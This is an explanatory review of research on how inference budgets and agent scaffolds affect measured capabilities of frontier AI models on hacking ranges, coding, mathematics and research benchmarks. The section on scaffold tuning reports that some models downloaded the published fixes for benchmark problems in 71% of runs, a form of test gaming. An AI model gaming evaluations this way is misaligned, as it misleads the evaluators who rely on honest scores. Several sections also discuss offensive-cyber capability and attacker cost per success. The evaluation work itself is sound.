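### Longer runs on hacking tasks

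In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, each reran some of their private hacking tasks with unusually large budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. A turn is one step of the loop between model and tools. Both compared models released in November 2025 with older ones.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and an attempt of 50 million tokens goes far beyond that limit. AISI therefore used context compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long run with a summary so that the model can carry on. (The budget also counts text that the model rereads at each step, so 50 million tokens is much less new writing than it sounds.)

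Older and newer models both solved more tasks with more tokens, but the newer ones kept improving up to larger budgets. AISI and Irregular concluded that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If going from 1 million to 2 million tokens adds 4 points, going from 25 million to 50 million also adds about 4, but takes 25 times as many extra tokens.

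Single attempts were still cheap enough for an attacker with one target to afford easily. AISI's most expensive run cost less than $60. Irregular's runs cost under $1 on average for easy challenges, up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and nearly $100 for a few of the hardest.

Irregular proposes choosing a budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If $2 attempts succeed 2% of the time, $10 attempts 25% of the time and $50 attempts 40% of the time, the cost per success is $100, $40 and $125. It falls at first because very short attempts almost never succeed, and rises later because many long attempts went wrong early. AISI and Irregular found this fall and rise on their difficult tasks. They suggest stopping at the budget with the lowest cost per success, but that seems better for estimating whether an attack would be profitable than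 for finding out what a model can do. In the example, an evaluator who stopped at $10 would report a 25% success rate and miss the 40% available to an attacker who could spend $50 per attempt.

AISI and Irregular ran too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely, and they couldn't separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model. They tested only hacking. They note that the gains may stop at high budgets for some software engineering tasks, based on results from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do.

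### One protocol for seven benchmarks

Three months later, a team at AISI tried the same idea in other fields. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 12 models, although the team ran no benchmark on more than ten of them. The main experiment used three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026.

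Each of the six models attempted five benchmarks. TerminalBench consists of command-line jobs, and SWE-Bench Pro involves making changes to real software projects. FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems, and the models could use code to work on them. Humanity's Last Exam has expert questions from many fields, and HealthBench has medical conversations that a second model grades against physicians' criteria. The models had no tools for these last two. McFadyen and colleagues also reused AISI's earlier data on 71 short hacking challenges and on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network.

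They used one simple scaffold throughout and changed the usual procedure in three ways. They raised the budget to between 5 million and 30 million tokens per attempt on the five main benchmarks, compacted the context once it passed 130,000 tokens, and let the model submit up to 999 answers per attempt. They stopped an attempt early if another model judged that three answers in a row meant the same thing.

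Each model attempted every task ten times. In five attempts, it received only a message that its answer had been saved. In the other five, the message also included whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. McFadyen and colleagues call this oracle feedback.

### How to read a capability curve

McFadyen and colleagues built their curves from complete runs instead of running a separate test at every budget. Let s be the best score that attempt i achieves, and let κ be the number of tokens it had used when it first achieved that score. The attempt's own curve is

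S_i(t) = s if κ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

The capability curve is the average over all N attempts:

S(t) = (1/N) × the sum of S_i(t).

Suppose a model makes four attempts. Three succeed, after 500,000, 3 million and 8 million tokens, and the fourth never does. The model's success rate is then 25% with a budget of 1 million tokens per attempt, 50% with 5 million and 75% with 10 million.

This method needs only one set of long runs to produce every point on the curve. But the curve can never fall, because a run still counts as a success if the model finds the right answer and then abandons it. The curve may also slightly understate success at small budgets, because a model told to finish within a million tokens might have submitted an answer sooner.

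To measure how fast a curve is still rising at the largest budget, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score y at that budget, the cap, with the score at half of it:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log10(2).

The gain per tenfold increase in tokens, g, is the gain from one doubling divided by log10(2) (about 0.301). If a score rises from 40% at 5 million tokens to 46% at 10 million, g is 6 / 0.301, or about 20 percentage points.

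They treat a curve as nearly flat when g is below 1. This standard is strict, because a g of 1 is a gain of only 0.3 points from the last doubling. With 100 tasks and ten attempts at each, four more successes in the thousand attempts are enough for a curve to count as still rising. The size of g therefore matters more than whether it is below 1.

By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the short hacking challenges at 50 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual budget.

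### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The table gives the average improvement between the largest budget that published evaluations typically use and the largest that McFadyen and colleagues tested. The last column roughly converts each gain into points per tenfold increase in budget, so that the rows can be compared.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
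|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues describe both software benchmarks as having little room for improvement beyond the usual budgets. This is accurate for SWE-Bench Pro, but a larger budget might well have shown a substantial improvement on TerminalBench. They raised the TerminalBench budget by only 37%, and the gain relative to that increase was nearly as steep as on FrontierMath.

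In July 2026, AISI reported a much bigger effect on the same two software benchmarks. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%, though AISI doesn't say whether this means 25 percentage points or a quarter more than before. The two results are compatible because they start from different budgets. Public TerminalBench rankings limit time instead of tokens, allowing 10 minutes to 3.3 hours depending on the task. McFadyen and colleagues estimated that these limits correspond to 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens, and measured the gain from the top of that range. For SWE-Bench Pro, the range was about 0.5 million to 16 million. By 7.3 million or 16 million tokens, a model has made most of the progress measured in the July comparison.

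The July figure is probably the better guide to what an ordinary TerminalBench test misses, since the median time limit is only 15 minutes. However, these usual budgets are all estimates. McFadyen and colleagues found no token limit in 42 of the 61 published sources they checked.

The gains also varied widely between models, averaging 11.7 points plus or minus 11.0 on FrontierMath and 11.9 plus or minus 10.4 on Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath result is the least reliable because the researchers used only 12 public problems. Each problem counts for more than 8 points, so the average gain is about one and a half problems. Newer models may also have seen some of the public problems in training. In May 2026, Epoch AI added a notice to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. Nobody has reported whether any of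 the 12 were among them, but if so, models could not solve those problems with any amount of compute.

McFadyen and colleagues suspect that extra tokens did so little for HealthBench scores because larger budgets help most when a model can search, test its work and correct it. A model writing code can run the code and read the error, while a model giving medical advice without tools can only reread its own advice. They also suggest that the grading model may not recognise better answers, or that their scaffold may suit the task badly.

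Pass/fail scoring can also flatten a curve. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored published runs from eight agent benchmarks and found that much of their apparent saturation came from reducing each run to a pass or a fail. When Hu reran part of Terminal-Bench, models with equal pass rates differed more than tenfold on quantities the tests didn't measure. If a program already passes its tests and extra tokens make it much faster, a pass/fail curve stays flat. This could explain some of the flatness on SWE-Bench Pro, but Hu didn't vary the budget and so doesn't show that it does.

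McFadyen and colleagues call their results a conservative lower bound on what simple methods can achieve. They used a single scaffold, with no elaborate search and no specialist tools for the main benchmarks.

### More answers, and knowing which one is right

Allowing several answers helped on all five main benchmarks. Counting a model's best result instead of its first answer raised the success rate by 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam, 14 on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, 10 on TerminalBench and 6 on FrontierMath. For HealthBench, which gives partial credit, McFadyen and colleagues counted answers above a fixed score as successes. Most of the HealthBench gain came within three answers, which may be why larger token budgets showed little gain on that benchmark.

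On Humanity's Last Exam, extra attempts added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but only 9 without that feedback. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no statistically clear difference to whether the model eventually succeeded.

Correctness feedback is realistic for some dangerous tasks. When someone uses a model to break into a server, both get immediate feedback on whether the attack worked. A months-long laboratory project would provide no such feedback, so results with oracle feedback may overstate how much the model could help with it.

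Even the results without feedback overstate what a user would get. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as solved if any answer in it was right, although a user would have no way to tell which one. When they scored only the first or the last answer, results fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, but there was none on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that reached a correct solution kept it. In a small trial, having another language model pick the best answer recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

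Evaluators can also use a fixed budget for one long attempt or split it across several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single attempt using the whole budget with ten attempts using a tenth each, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten shorter attempts |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% |
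| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% |

Ten fresh attempts help with questions that a model can answer quickly but not reliably. On longer tasks, each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress. Splitting the token budget among ten attempts scored higher than a single attempt above roughly 220,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only above 5 million on TerminalBench and 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro. An evaluator who split a small budget this way on a software task would get a lower score than one who used it all on a single attempt.

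Newer models gained less from splitting compute across several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A test that uses repeated short runs instead of one long run may therefore underestimate newer models more than earlier ones.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher at a large budget because it solves tasks that earlier models could not, solves the same tasks more often, or needs fewer tokens for each task. McFadyen and colleagues separated these effects by looking at individual tasks.

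They define **reach** as the share of tasks a model solves in at least two independent attempts, so a single lucky success doesn't count. **Reliability** is the share of attempts that succeed on the tasks within a model's reach. **Efficiency** is the number of output tokens a successful attempt needs. For example, a model that solves a task in two of five attempts has reached it with 40% reliability. If its successor solves the task in all five attempts, reach is unchanged and reliability rises to 100%.

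Reach improved on all six benchmarks they analysed this way. They estimate that the newest model was more likely than the oldest to reach a task of average difficulty, by 49 points on the short hacking challenges, 25 points on TerminalBench and about 4 points on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. On the hacking challenges, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, reach and reliability both improved most on the harder tasks.

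Efficiency improved less consistently. The newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on the hacking challenges, and about two-thirds as many on TerminalBench. Efficiency did not clearly change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models solve harder tasks, which take more tokens, so some of the improvement could be hidden. But the overall pattern was the same when the researchers looked only at tasks that every model could solve.

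If newer models gain more from each extra token, a test with a fixed budget understates their abilities more than those of older models, and progress looks slower than it is. AISI draws this conclusion for agents in general, and the detailed results support it on the hacking challenges, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, where newer models' scores rose more steeply as budgets grew. McFadyen and colleagues found little or no such trend on the other three benchmarks. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the benchmark.

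### Longer tasks need larger budgets

How large a budget does a task need? AISI found that the time a skilled human would take is a useful predictor. For 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, it took the cheapest successful run by any model and compared the tokens used with the human time. The relationship follows a power law:

tokens needed ≈ a × (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0.

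A task that takes a human ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI also gives a rule of thumb, best treated as a loose guide: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures rise faster than the formula allows, since a 40-hour week should need at most 40 times as many tokens as an hour, not a thousand times as many.

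Individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, and AISI has tested it only in hacking and software. The data also exclude tasks that no model solved, including long tasks that needed more tokens than anyone allowed, so the true relationship could be steeper.

A token limit lowers scores more on long tasks than on short ones, because the model can complete its attempt at a short task but runs out of tokens partway through a long one. If an evaluator then concludes that the model can't handle long tasks, the limit may have produced that result.

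The Last Ones is a cyber range, a practice network that an agent can attack without harming anyone. The agent has to steal data from a protected internal database in 32 steps, which involve exploring the network, stealing passwords, moving from machine to machine and reverse-engineering unfamiliar software. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. No model finished until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens, or about 1.5 million per hour of human work. An evaluator with a limit of 10 million tokens would have seen every model fail, including those that can finish with more.

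AISI ran five models on The Last Ones with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Three were still making progress at that limit, and two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, probably levelled off because it had got as far as it could, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the newest, probably because it had already completed most of the steps on average.

A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control network. Doroshenko (2026) reports in *AI Benchmark Digest* that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 0.1 steps with 10 million tokens and 1.4 with 100 million. These were the best results at each budget in June 2026. With the larger budget, a model that had seemed incapable of the attack made some early progress, but it was still far from completing it.

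AISI found that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months. The sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings, which would take new models about 13 months at that rate.

For models released over the previous year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, it doubles about every 3 months at the larger one. A government that plans its safeguards around the 4.7-month figure would have less time than it expects. AISI fitted these trends to a small number of leading models, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

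Some evaluators have used budgets well above 100 million tokens. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, a model has to rebuild an existing program from scratch. AISI reports that a recent model, using up to a billion tokens, made progress that earlier models couldn't on work that would take a human engineer weeks. This shows that a model can make use of a budget that large, but not how much of the progress came from the budget, because the model was also newer.

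### Whether training sets a limit on useful compute

An evaluator can't keep raising the budget forever, so it would help to know where the gains stop. When developers train a reasoning model with reinforcement learning, each attempt has a maximum length. Gains might stop at about that length, since the model wasn't trained on longer attempts, or they might continue beyond it.

Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, calls the second possibility **compute extrapolation**, which means that a model keeps improving with more compute per task than it used in training. Suppose a developer trains a model with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task. Without compute extrapolation, the model would stop improving at about 100,000 tokens, but with it, a million tokens or even a billion might help. Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 lacked compute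 extrapolation, and that developers only began to achieve it during the past twelve months, perhaps only in some fields.

A single enormous task in training would make the simple definition useless, because the model would have used a huge amount of compute once without learning much from it. Tillman therefore measures from a point N, chosen so that 99% of training compute went to tasks that used at most N each. He then describes compute extrapolation with two numbers.

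The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. If a model keeps improving up to 20 times N and then stops, its ceiling is 20. Tillman expects many methods to have an extremely high ceiling or none.

The slope compares the gains beyond N with what the curve below N would predict. Let f be a curve fitted to performance at budgets up to N. At a larger budget x, the slope p is the number that satisfies

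actual performance = f(N) + p × [f(x) − f(N)].

Suppose the model scores 40% at N, and the fitted curve predicts 60% at ten times N. If it actually scores 50%, it has made half the predicted gain, so p is 0.5. A slope of 1 would mean that the model uses unfamiliar amounts of compute as effectively as familiar ones, and a slope of 0 would mean that the extra compute does not improve its score.

The timing in Tillman's account fits AISI's finding that models from about November 2025 onward made better use of long runs. But AISI's curves can't confirm the account, because outsiders don't know how much compute developers used per task in training. The models AISI tested may have kept improving at 50 million tokens because they had trained on very long tasks, which the developers could check because they know that figure.

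If gains stopped at N, a developer could evaluate at N and be fairly confident that more tokens would add little. With strong compute extrapolation, the developer has no obvious point at which to stop adding tokens, and a test can miss abilities that never appeared in training either.

### Results from newer models

The newest model in AISI's studies dates from April 2026. Several groups have tested newer models with different compute budgets, mostly on AI research tasks.

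Induction Labs published the FrontierML benchmark in October 2026. An agent gets 12 hours, a small computer and a wallet holding $10, $50 or $200 to produce a machine-learning system for each of 21 tasks. Clark's *Import AI 481* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.4 with $10 and 58.8 with $200, and EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) adds that it scored 52.4 with $50. Its score rose by about 10 points per tenfold increase in money both from $10 to $50 and from $50 to $200, with no sign of levelling off. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, gained only about 3 points per tenfold increase, going from 25.5 to 29.6.

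This resembles AISI's finding that stronger models make better use of a larger budget. It isn't a direct replication, because the money pays for training compute and data as well as model tokens. An agent could spend $200 on training a better image model without using more tokens to reason about the task.

Compared with people, AI agents seem to gain more from a larger budget than they did in the first tests of this kind. On RE-Bench, Wijk (2025) reported that human experts gained more from extra time than AI agents did. The humans only narrowly beat the best agent when both had 8 hours, but scored twice as high when both had 32 hours. On FrontierML, a human researcher scored 56 with $10 and 66.1 with $200. The human scored higher than Opus 5.5 at both budgets, but Opus 5.5 gained 13 points from the larger budget while the human gained 10. The two benchmarks use different tasks and kinds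 of budget, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it no longer looks safe to assume that agents quickly run out of useful things to do.

Results can also keep improving over runs that last several days. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists 153 runs in which 18 models worked on their own for up to several days, trying to train a small language model with as little training as possible. The best run by Anthropic's Fable 5 had closed roughly 41% of the gap to the human record after 24 hours and 82% after 8.7 days. Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly ahead of Kimi K3 after one day, but Kimi K3 finished well ahead after running for longer. These are the best results for each model, and some models had much more time than others, so they show that long runs can help but not how much a typical run would gain. The task also suits long runs unusually well, because the agent can measure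 the effect of every idea it tries.

In *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of 48 tasks in which agents try to recreate the contributions of computer-science papers, the leading agent also changed with the amount of money allowed per run. Each of the 12 models was run only once per task, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

*RSI Arena* (2026) provides contrary evidence. Ten agents each trained a language model, and people rated the results. Agents that used more GPU time did not produce better models. The correlation was −0.21 with human ratings and −0.01 with progress on benchmarks. Two agents that used about 1,000 GPU hours each got lower ratings than one that used 19.

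This result contradicts AISI's curves less directly than it seems to, because the chip time went into training the new models rather than into the agents' own reasoning, and each agent decided how much to use. Testing whether a budget matters requires giving the same agent different budgets, as AISI did. But the result does show that agents can use compute badly. Eight of the ten agents also used less than half of their credit for calling other models, so raising that limit alone would probably have changed little for them.

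## Experiments that vary the scaffold and the tools

A larger token budget lets a model work for longer in the same way, whereas a different scaffold changes how it works. Researchers have measured this effect by running the same model on the same tasks in different scaffolds. Some found gaps of nearly 30 percentage points, while others found differences too small to distinguish from chance.

### How the main scaffolds work

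Many papers call a scaffold a harness. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, break it into three procedures, which they call C, U and T. If s is the record of a run so far (the conversation, files and remaining budget), each step goes as follows:

1. C(s) selects the text that the model will read.
2. The model replies with an action.
3. U carries out the action and adds the result to s.
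4. T(s) decides whether to stop or go round again.

The simplest common scaffold design is ReAct, a loop that alternates reasoning and acting. Suppose a model has to find the tallest building in the town where a certain novelist was born. It writes a line of reasoning and a web search query about the novelist. The scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the name of the town, searches for its buildings, and continues until it submits an answer. The loop doesn't require the model to plan ahead or check its work.

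*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested a version of the planner-then-executor scaffold in which the model first writes a detailed plan without tools. The scaffold then opens a new conversation containing the plan, and the same model follows it with tools. This can keep a long task on course, but the planner has seen no search results, so a wrong guess in the plan may mislead the executor.

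Other designs use several copies of the model. In Triframe, a scaffold built by METR, one copy gives strategic advice before every action, several copies each propose an action, and several more compare the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated proposal. This helps if the model is better at recognising a good action than at producing one first time, but it uses many model calls for each step. Starace's planner-actor-rater scaffold checks the model's work less often. A planner lists the next steps, an actor works until it has an answer, and a rater accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason.

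OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, two commercial coding scaffolds, are both simple loops. Codex has a sophisticated file editor, and Claude Code lets the model start further copies of itself to search code or plan. Both have much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

### Five comparisons

METR made an early comparison in 2024, using versions of GPT-4, and another in February 2026. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared their own simple scaffold with the best public one on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Starace used GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a workshop paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, compared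 three open-source coding scaffolds.

| Comparison | Models | Tasks | Results for the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2024 | GPT-4 | 195 mixed agent tasks | 30% with a basic scaffold, 38% with the best |
| Pimpale and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 33% with a simple scaffold, 62.2% with the best public one |
| METR, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | METR's time-horizon tasks | No significant difference |
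| Starace | Five models from three companies | 139 GAIA questions | Gaps of 3 to 28 points |
| Vats and Golev | Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 | 50 command-line tasks | Gaps of 0 to 8 points |

METR's first study also measured how much OpenAI's own post-training had improved GPT-4. In the basic scaffold, the raw pre-trained model solved 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 release solved 30%. The 5% is probably too low, because METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. METR then improved the release's scaffold with better prompts and tools for browsing, file editing and images. It also had the agent propose eight actions at each step and used a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings to pick one. These changes raised the score from 30% to 38%, which was not a statistically significant gain. Each score has a margin of about 6 points, so if the two scores are independent,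 the true gain could be anywhere from zero to about 16 points.

In 2026, METR tested whether its general-purpose scaffolds were understating time horizons compared with commercial products. It ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. To judge the uncertainty, METR repeatedly redrew its set of tasks at random and recalculated the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these redraws, almost exactly what no difference would produce. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Claude Code's score still seemed to be rising at the limit of 8 million tokens, so METR tried 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed.

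The largest gap in Starace's study needs more careful interpretation. The table below shows the share of correct answers on the harder of the two GAIA levels tested, excluding runs interrupted by a software fault.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner then executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
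| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

Opus scored 28 points higher with the planner-actor-rater scaffold than with ReAct, but the fault interrupted 43 of its 258 runs with that scaffold and none with ReAct. Counting those runs as failures cuts the gap to 14 points. The true gap is probably between the two figures, because the interrupted runs may have involved harder questions.

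ReAct also gave the model a web browser to operate, whereas the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Opus's gap might come from the tools, the loop or both. The two scaffolds with identical tools differ by only 1 point on Opus, or 4 with the interrupted runs counted as failures. But they differ by 11 points on Gemini and by 20 to 26 on Haiku, so the way a scaffold organises the work can matter a lot by itself. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which probably makes a scaffold that forces a model to plan more helpful than it would be in ordinary use.

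Vats and Golev found that the scaffold mattered much more for cost than for success. Qwen solved 48% to 50% of the tasks in all three scaffolds. It used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in a scaffold called Goose and 1.15 million in one called OpenCode, a 40-fold difference. Some of that may come from differences in how the scaffolds count tokens. MiniMax ranged from 38% to 46%. (The paper's breakdown of failures gives slightly different totals, with a largest gap of 10 points.)

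### Why the results disagree

The gap between two scaffolds depends as much on the worse one as on the better one. METR compared the commercial products with the two scaffolds it uses for most of its time-horizon measurements. Pimpale and colleagues deliberately used a simple scaffold that gave the model a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and stopped it after 50 messages. The best public scaffolds usually allow more inference compute and use separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing tests and retrying. The 29-point gap is therefore due partly to a larger compute budget and partly to a better scaffold.

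A baseline can also be weak by accident. In METR's 2024 study, AutoGPT and a ready-made version of ReAct both did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) mentions a more extreme case from another study, in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A developer who used such an incomplete connection in a safety test would badly underestimate the model and couldn't tell from the score alone.

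The best scaffold for one model can be a poor choice for another. Suppose model A scores 60% in scaffold X and 40% in scaffold Y, while model B scores 40% in X and 60% in Y. Both scaffolds average 50%, but using the wrong one lowers each model's score by 20 points. Starace's results partly fit this pattern, since the scaffold with a plan and an executor was Gemini's best and Haiku's worst. In METR's preliminary results, too, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe.

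Wang and colleagues measured how much the scaffold affects scores across five open models, five scaffolds and 107 medical tasks. They split the variation in average scores into parts due to the model, the scaffold and particular pairings of the two, with a remainder from repeated runs. The scaffold and the pairings together accounted for about a quarter of the variation. Much of the difference between scaffolds came from how often the agent produced an answer at all, rather than from the quality of its answers.

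Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and a minimal scaffold called mini-SWE-agent on problems from SWE-bench Verified. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two on a set of 445 problems. They traced the gap to how the scaffolds handled replies that exceeded the maximum length. Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 runs that ended this way failed. Raising the limit recovered some of the lost problems, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

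Training also affects how well a model works with a given scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. Developers can try to prevent this by training on data that covers many tools and formats. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the developer's report on that model, credits such data for the model's ability to transfer well between scaffolds. Liu and Han's results support this on the 445 problems, where the model's scores in the three scaffolds differed by at most about 2 points. On 45 harder problems, though, it scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, the largest gap in their study.

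The effect of scaffolds and tools also depends on the kind of task. A command line is enough for most software repair, but GAIA questions depend on finding and reading outside information, so the choice of web tool can matter more. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly the same models rank under different scaffolds. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the rankings scored 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, which involves reproducing published research, and 0.15 for a set of web-browsing tasks, though the second figure is very uncertain. Even within programming, Vats and Golev found that one scaffold solved 69% of the tasks that required a new program, while each of the others solved 38%, though this comparison used only eight tasks.

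METR's null result seems hard to reconcile with the experience of many programmers. A forum post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argues that much of the real-world improvement during 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models. Both could be right, because people mostly use these products interactively and correct the agent as it works, while METR's agents get no such help. A scaffold that makes an agent easier to supervise may add little when the agent works alone. In METR's tests, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

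Public rankings also show large gaps between scaffolds running the same model, because teams adjust their scaffolds to the benchmark before they submit. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined models listed on the SWE-bench ranking with more than one scaffold. The median gap between a model's best and worst entries was 15.6 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores spanned 29.8 points across nine scaffolds. Repeat entries with the same model and scaffold differed by a median of 5.4 points, so chance and small updates explain only part of the spread. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects other reported gaps, including 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified.

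These gains matter even though they come from tuning, because someone who wants a model to do one dangerous thing will also tune the scaffold to that thing, as Google's researchers did for software flaws in Project Naptime. METR's null result for two general coding products is weak evidence of what such an effort could achieve. But evaluators do need to check that the extra successes are genuine. When Liu and Han first ran their tests with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix for the problem in 71% of their runs, which would have made them look better at repairing software than they were. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off internet access.

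Finally, many of these studies are too small to detect the differences being tested. Liu and Han repeated runs with nothing changed and found that typically 13% of outcomes on their 45 hardest problems switched between pass and fail. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%. Two runs with different scaffolds would therefore disagree on about six of the 45 problems. Even if all six favoured the same scaffold, a split that lopsided would arise by chance with probability 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 3%. A five-to-one split would not be statistically significant.

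By their calculation, a test with 45 problems would detect a true 13-point difference only about half the time, and one with 445 problems would detect a 5-point difference about 80% of the time. Vats and Golev's 50 tasks could therefore easily have missed a difference of 10 points. Random variation can also make two scaffolds appear to differ when they don't. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Liu and Han found almost no difference between mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode in their first run, but in one repeat run mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower, a statistically significant difference.

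Equal averages can also hide the advantage of trying more than one scaffold. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% on a version of CORE-Bench in each of two scaffolds, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Choosing the best available scaffold for each task would have given 100%. Some of this gain comes from extra attempts, since repeating a run in one scaffold also changes some outcomes. An attacker who can tell when an attack has worked benefits whether the gain comes from switching scaffolds or from repeated attempts.

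### Changing one part at a time

Comparing whole scaffolds doesn't show which part made the difference. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one scaffold and varied three parts of it. The first was a written plan that the scaffold showed the model at every step and let it update. The second was a set of special tools for reading, searching and editing files, which they compared with a bare command line. The third was context management, which uses methods such as compaction to keep a long conversation within the context window, the amount of text the model can read at once.

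The experiments used three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 model and one model from Mistral. The table gives the change in the SWE-bench Verified score, in percentage points, from adding each part. The last two columns compare the average of four context management methods with no context management.

| Model | Plan | Special tools | Context management, 32,000-token window | Context management, 128,000-token window |
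|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | +11.6 | +15.0 | +12 | 0 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | −2.6 | +1.6 | +30 | +4 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | −2.0 | −3.6 | +48 | +6 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 128B | −0.4 | +23.2 | +52 | 0 |

The plan helped the smallest model by keeping its runs from ending early. The share of that model's runs that ended before it had edited any file was 69% without the plan and 28% with it. For the two strongest models, the plan mostly reduced repeated checking after a fix, which cut the cost by about 30% and changed accuracy very little.

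The smallest model did worse without the special tools largely because it often kept calling them after Fan and colleagues had removed them. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, this ended 66% of its runs. Much of the lost score therefore reflects a mismatch between the commands it learned in training and the ones available, and is weak evidence of whether it could repair software. The effect of the tools also depended heavily on the task. They raised the Mistral model's score by 23 points on SWE-bench but lowered it by nearly 7 on Terminal-Bench, where most of the work happens on the command line anyway.

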